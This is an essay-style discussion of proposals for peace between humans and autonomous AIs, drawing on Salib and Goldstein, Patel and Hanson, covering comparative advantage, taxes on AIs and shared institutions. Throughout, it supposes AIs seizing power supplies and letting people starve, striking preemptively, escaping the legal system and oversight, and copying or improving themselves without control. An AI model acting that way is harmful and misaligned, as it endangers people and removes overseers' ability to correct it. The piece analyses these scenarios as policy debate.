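The model's peace can last only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein explain comparative advantage with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI that was short of chips might hire people for the same reason, since people don't need advanced chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI that was short of it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

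In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan raised two more problems. People might find some work through comparative advantage but earn less than they need to live. It might also take an AI longer to explain a job to a person than to do it. Even sweeping around the AI's computers could be too complicated to explain if some parts were safe to touch only with a certain kind of broom. Salib agreed that both problems were possible.

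It would be worse if both sides knew when trade would end. If they knew that human work would become worthless in 2050, each would expect a war then and want to strike slightly earlier. The other would foresee this and want to strike earlier still, and so on back to the present. Salib accepted that this reasoning would lead to immediate war if the date were predictable and reasonably near. Filan asked whether people should then avoid finding out how long their work would stay valuable. Salib thought it was probably better to know, because people could use the law to steer towards a future in which trade continued.

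Salib and Goldstein also accept that their peace would fail if an AI became so powerful that it could win a war while losing almost nothing. They would therefore deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. AIs that broke these rules could lose money or the right to make certain contracts.

Parts of this scheme could survive if AIs found a cheaper private way to protect their property from one another. The model treats all AIs as a single player, so it leaves out the threats A and B pose to each other. A and B could settle all their own disputes by private treaty and still find it worthwhile to buy H's labour. The penalties are more vulnerable, because barring A from the courts would matter much less if A could make binding deals with B without them.

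Salib doubts that private methods would be good enough, and argued in conversation with Filan that reputation works best in small, close-knit groups and that complex economies need courts to back up deals between strangers. This is a good reason to expect that AIs would want legal rights at first. The argument applies less to AIs that control their own hardware and can inspect a stranger's code before making a deal.

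### Giving AIs a stake in the system

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar case but puts less weight on human labour. Patel expects AIs to outcompete humans economically, leaving humans to depend on income from their investments and from taxes that AIs pay. To protect that income, Patel wants AIs to do well enough under existing laws that they have no reason to leave the legal system.

Patel thinks humans start in a strong bargaining position. Companies run by AIs could build their own civilisation in a desert, but they would grow faster by leasing factories and buying power from humans. Any AI that left would fall behind those that stayed, as long as the rules weren't too burdensome. Patel compares the AIs to Americans with six-figure salaries, who pay roughly a fifth of their income to support old people. They pay because it is easier than emigrating or becoming outlaws, not out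 of love for the old, and they might well leave if the tax were 99 percent.

The highest tax AIs would accept depends on how much leaving would cost them. If leaving would cost them 30 percent of their income, they would stay and pay a 20 percent tax. If private enforcement and factories of their own cut that cost to 3 percent, they would pay at most 3 percent. That needn't be a disaster for humans, because in an AI economy a thousand times the size of today's, a 3 percent tax would raise 30 times the world's present output. But the argument doesn't rule out the cost of leaving falling to zero.

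AIs could also stay and change the law. Critics of Patel's proposal point out that groups rarely keep political power after they lose economic power. Governments can control a company like Apple partly because they depend on human workers and taxpayers, and they might take less notice of humans once AIs produced nearly everything. Autonomous AIs could lawfully challenge a tax that supported people who did no work, either in court or by persuading voters that it was unfair.

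*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* quotes a comparison between people who live off their capital in such a world and the landed aristocrats who dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Humans would be trying to keep the same position while a much more productive group grew up beside them, which Europe's aristocrats mostly failed to do.

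### Using the same institutions for both groups

Hanson advises preventing a separate system for AIs from developing. *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances of shared interest include members of both groups. They should use the same or at least similar institutions to keep the peace within each group and between the two, and those institutions should distinguish between humans and robots as little as possible.

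To make agreements, humans and AIs need only know what behaviour to expect from each other and be able to translate each other's languages. Humans could probably do both even with AIs far more capable than themselves.

Hanson's advice would be hard to follow once AIs had found a faster alternative to the courts. If two AIs could settle a dispute in a second by inspecting each other's code, and a court took a month, they would stop going to court. Other AIs would do the same, and eventually few would need the courts to work. Humans could be excluded this way without anyone deciding to exclude them. The advice is more useful for designing the new devices before AIs depend on them. For example, engineers could build AI payment systems on open ledgers, and a treaty could define an owner as anyone who holds a valid key.

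Equal treatment can also conflict with other precautions. Salib and Goldstein want to deny AIs the rights to privacy and reproduction that humans have, because AIs could use those rights to become too strong to control. Those restrictions would make the formal distinction between humans and AIs that Hanson wants to minimise, and they would give AIs a common grievance. But identical rules could harm humans, who might be unable to meet deadlines that suited AIs.
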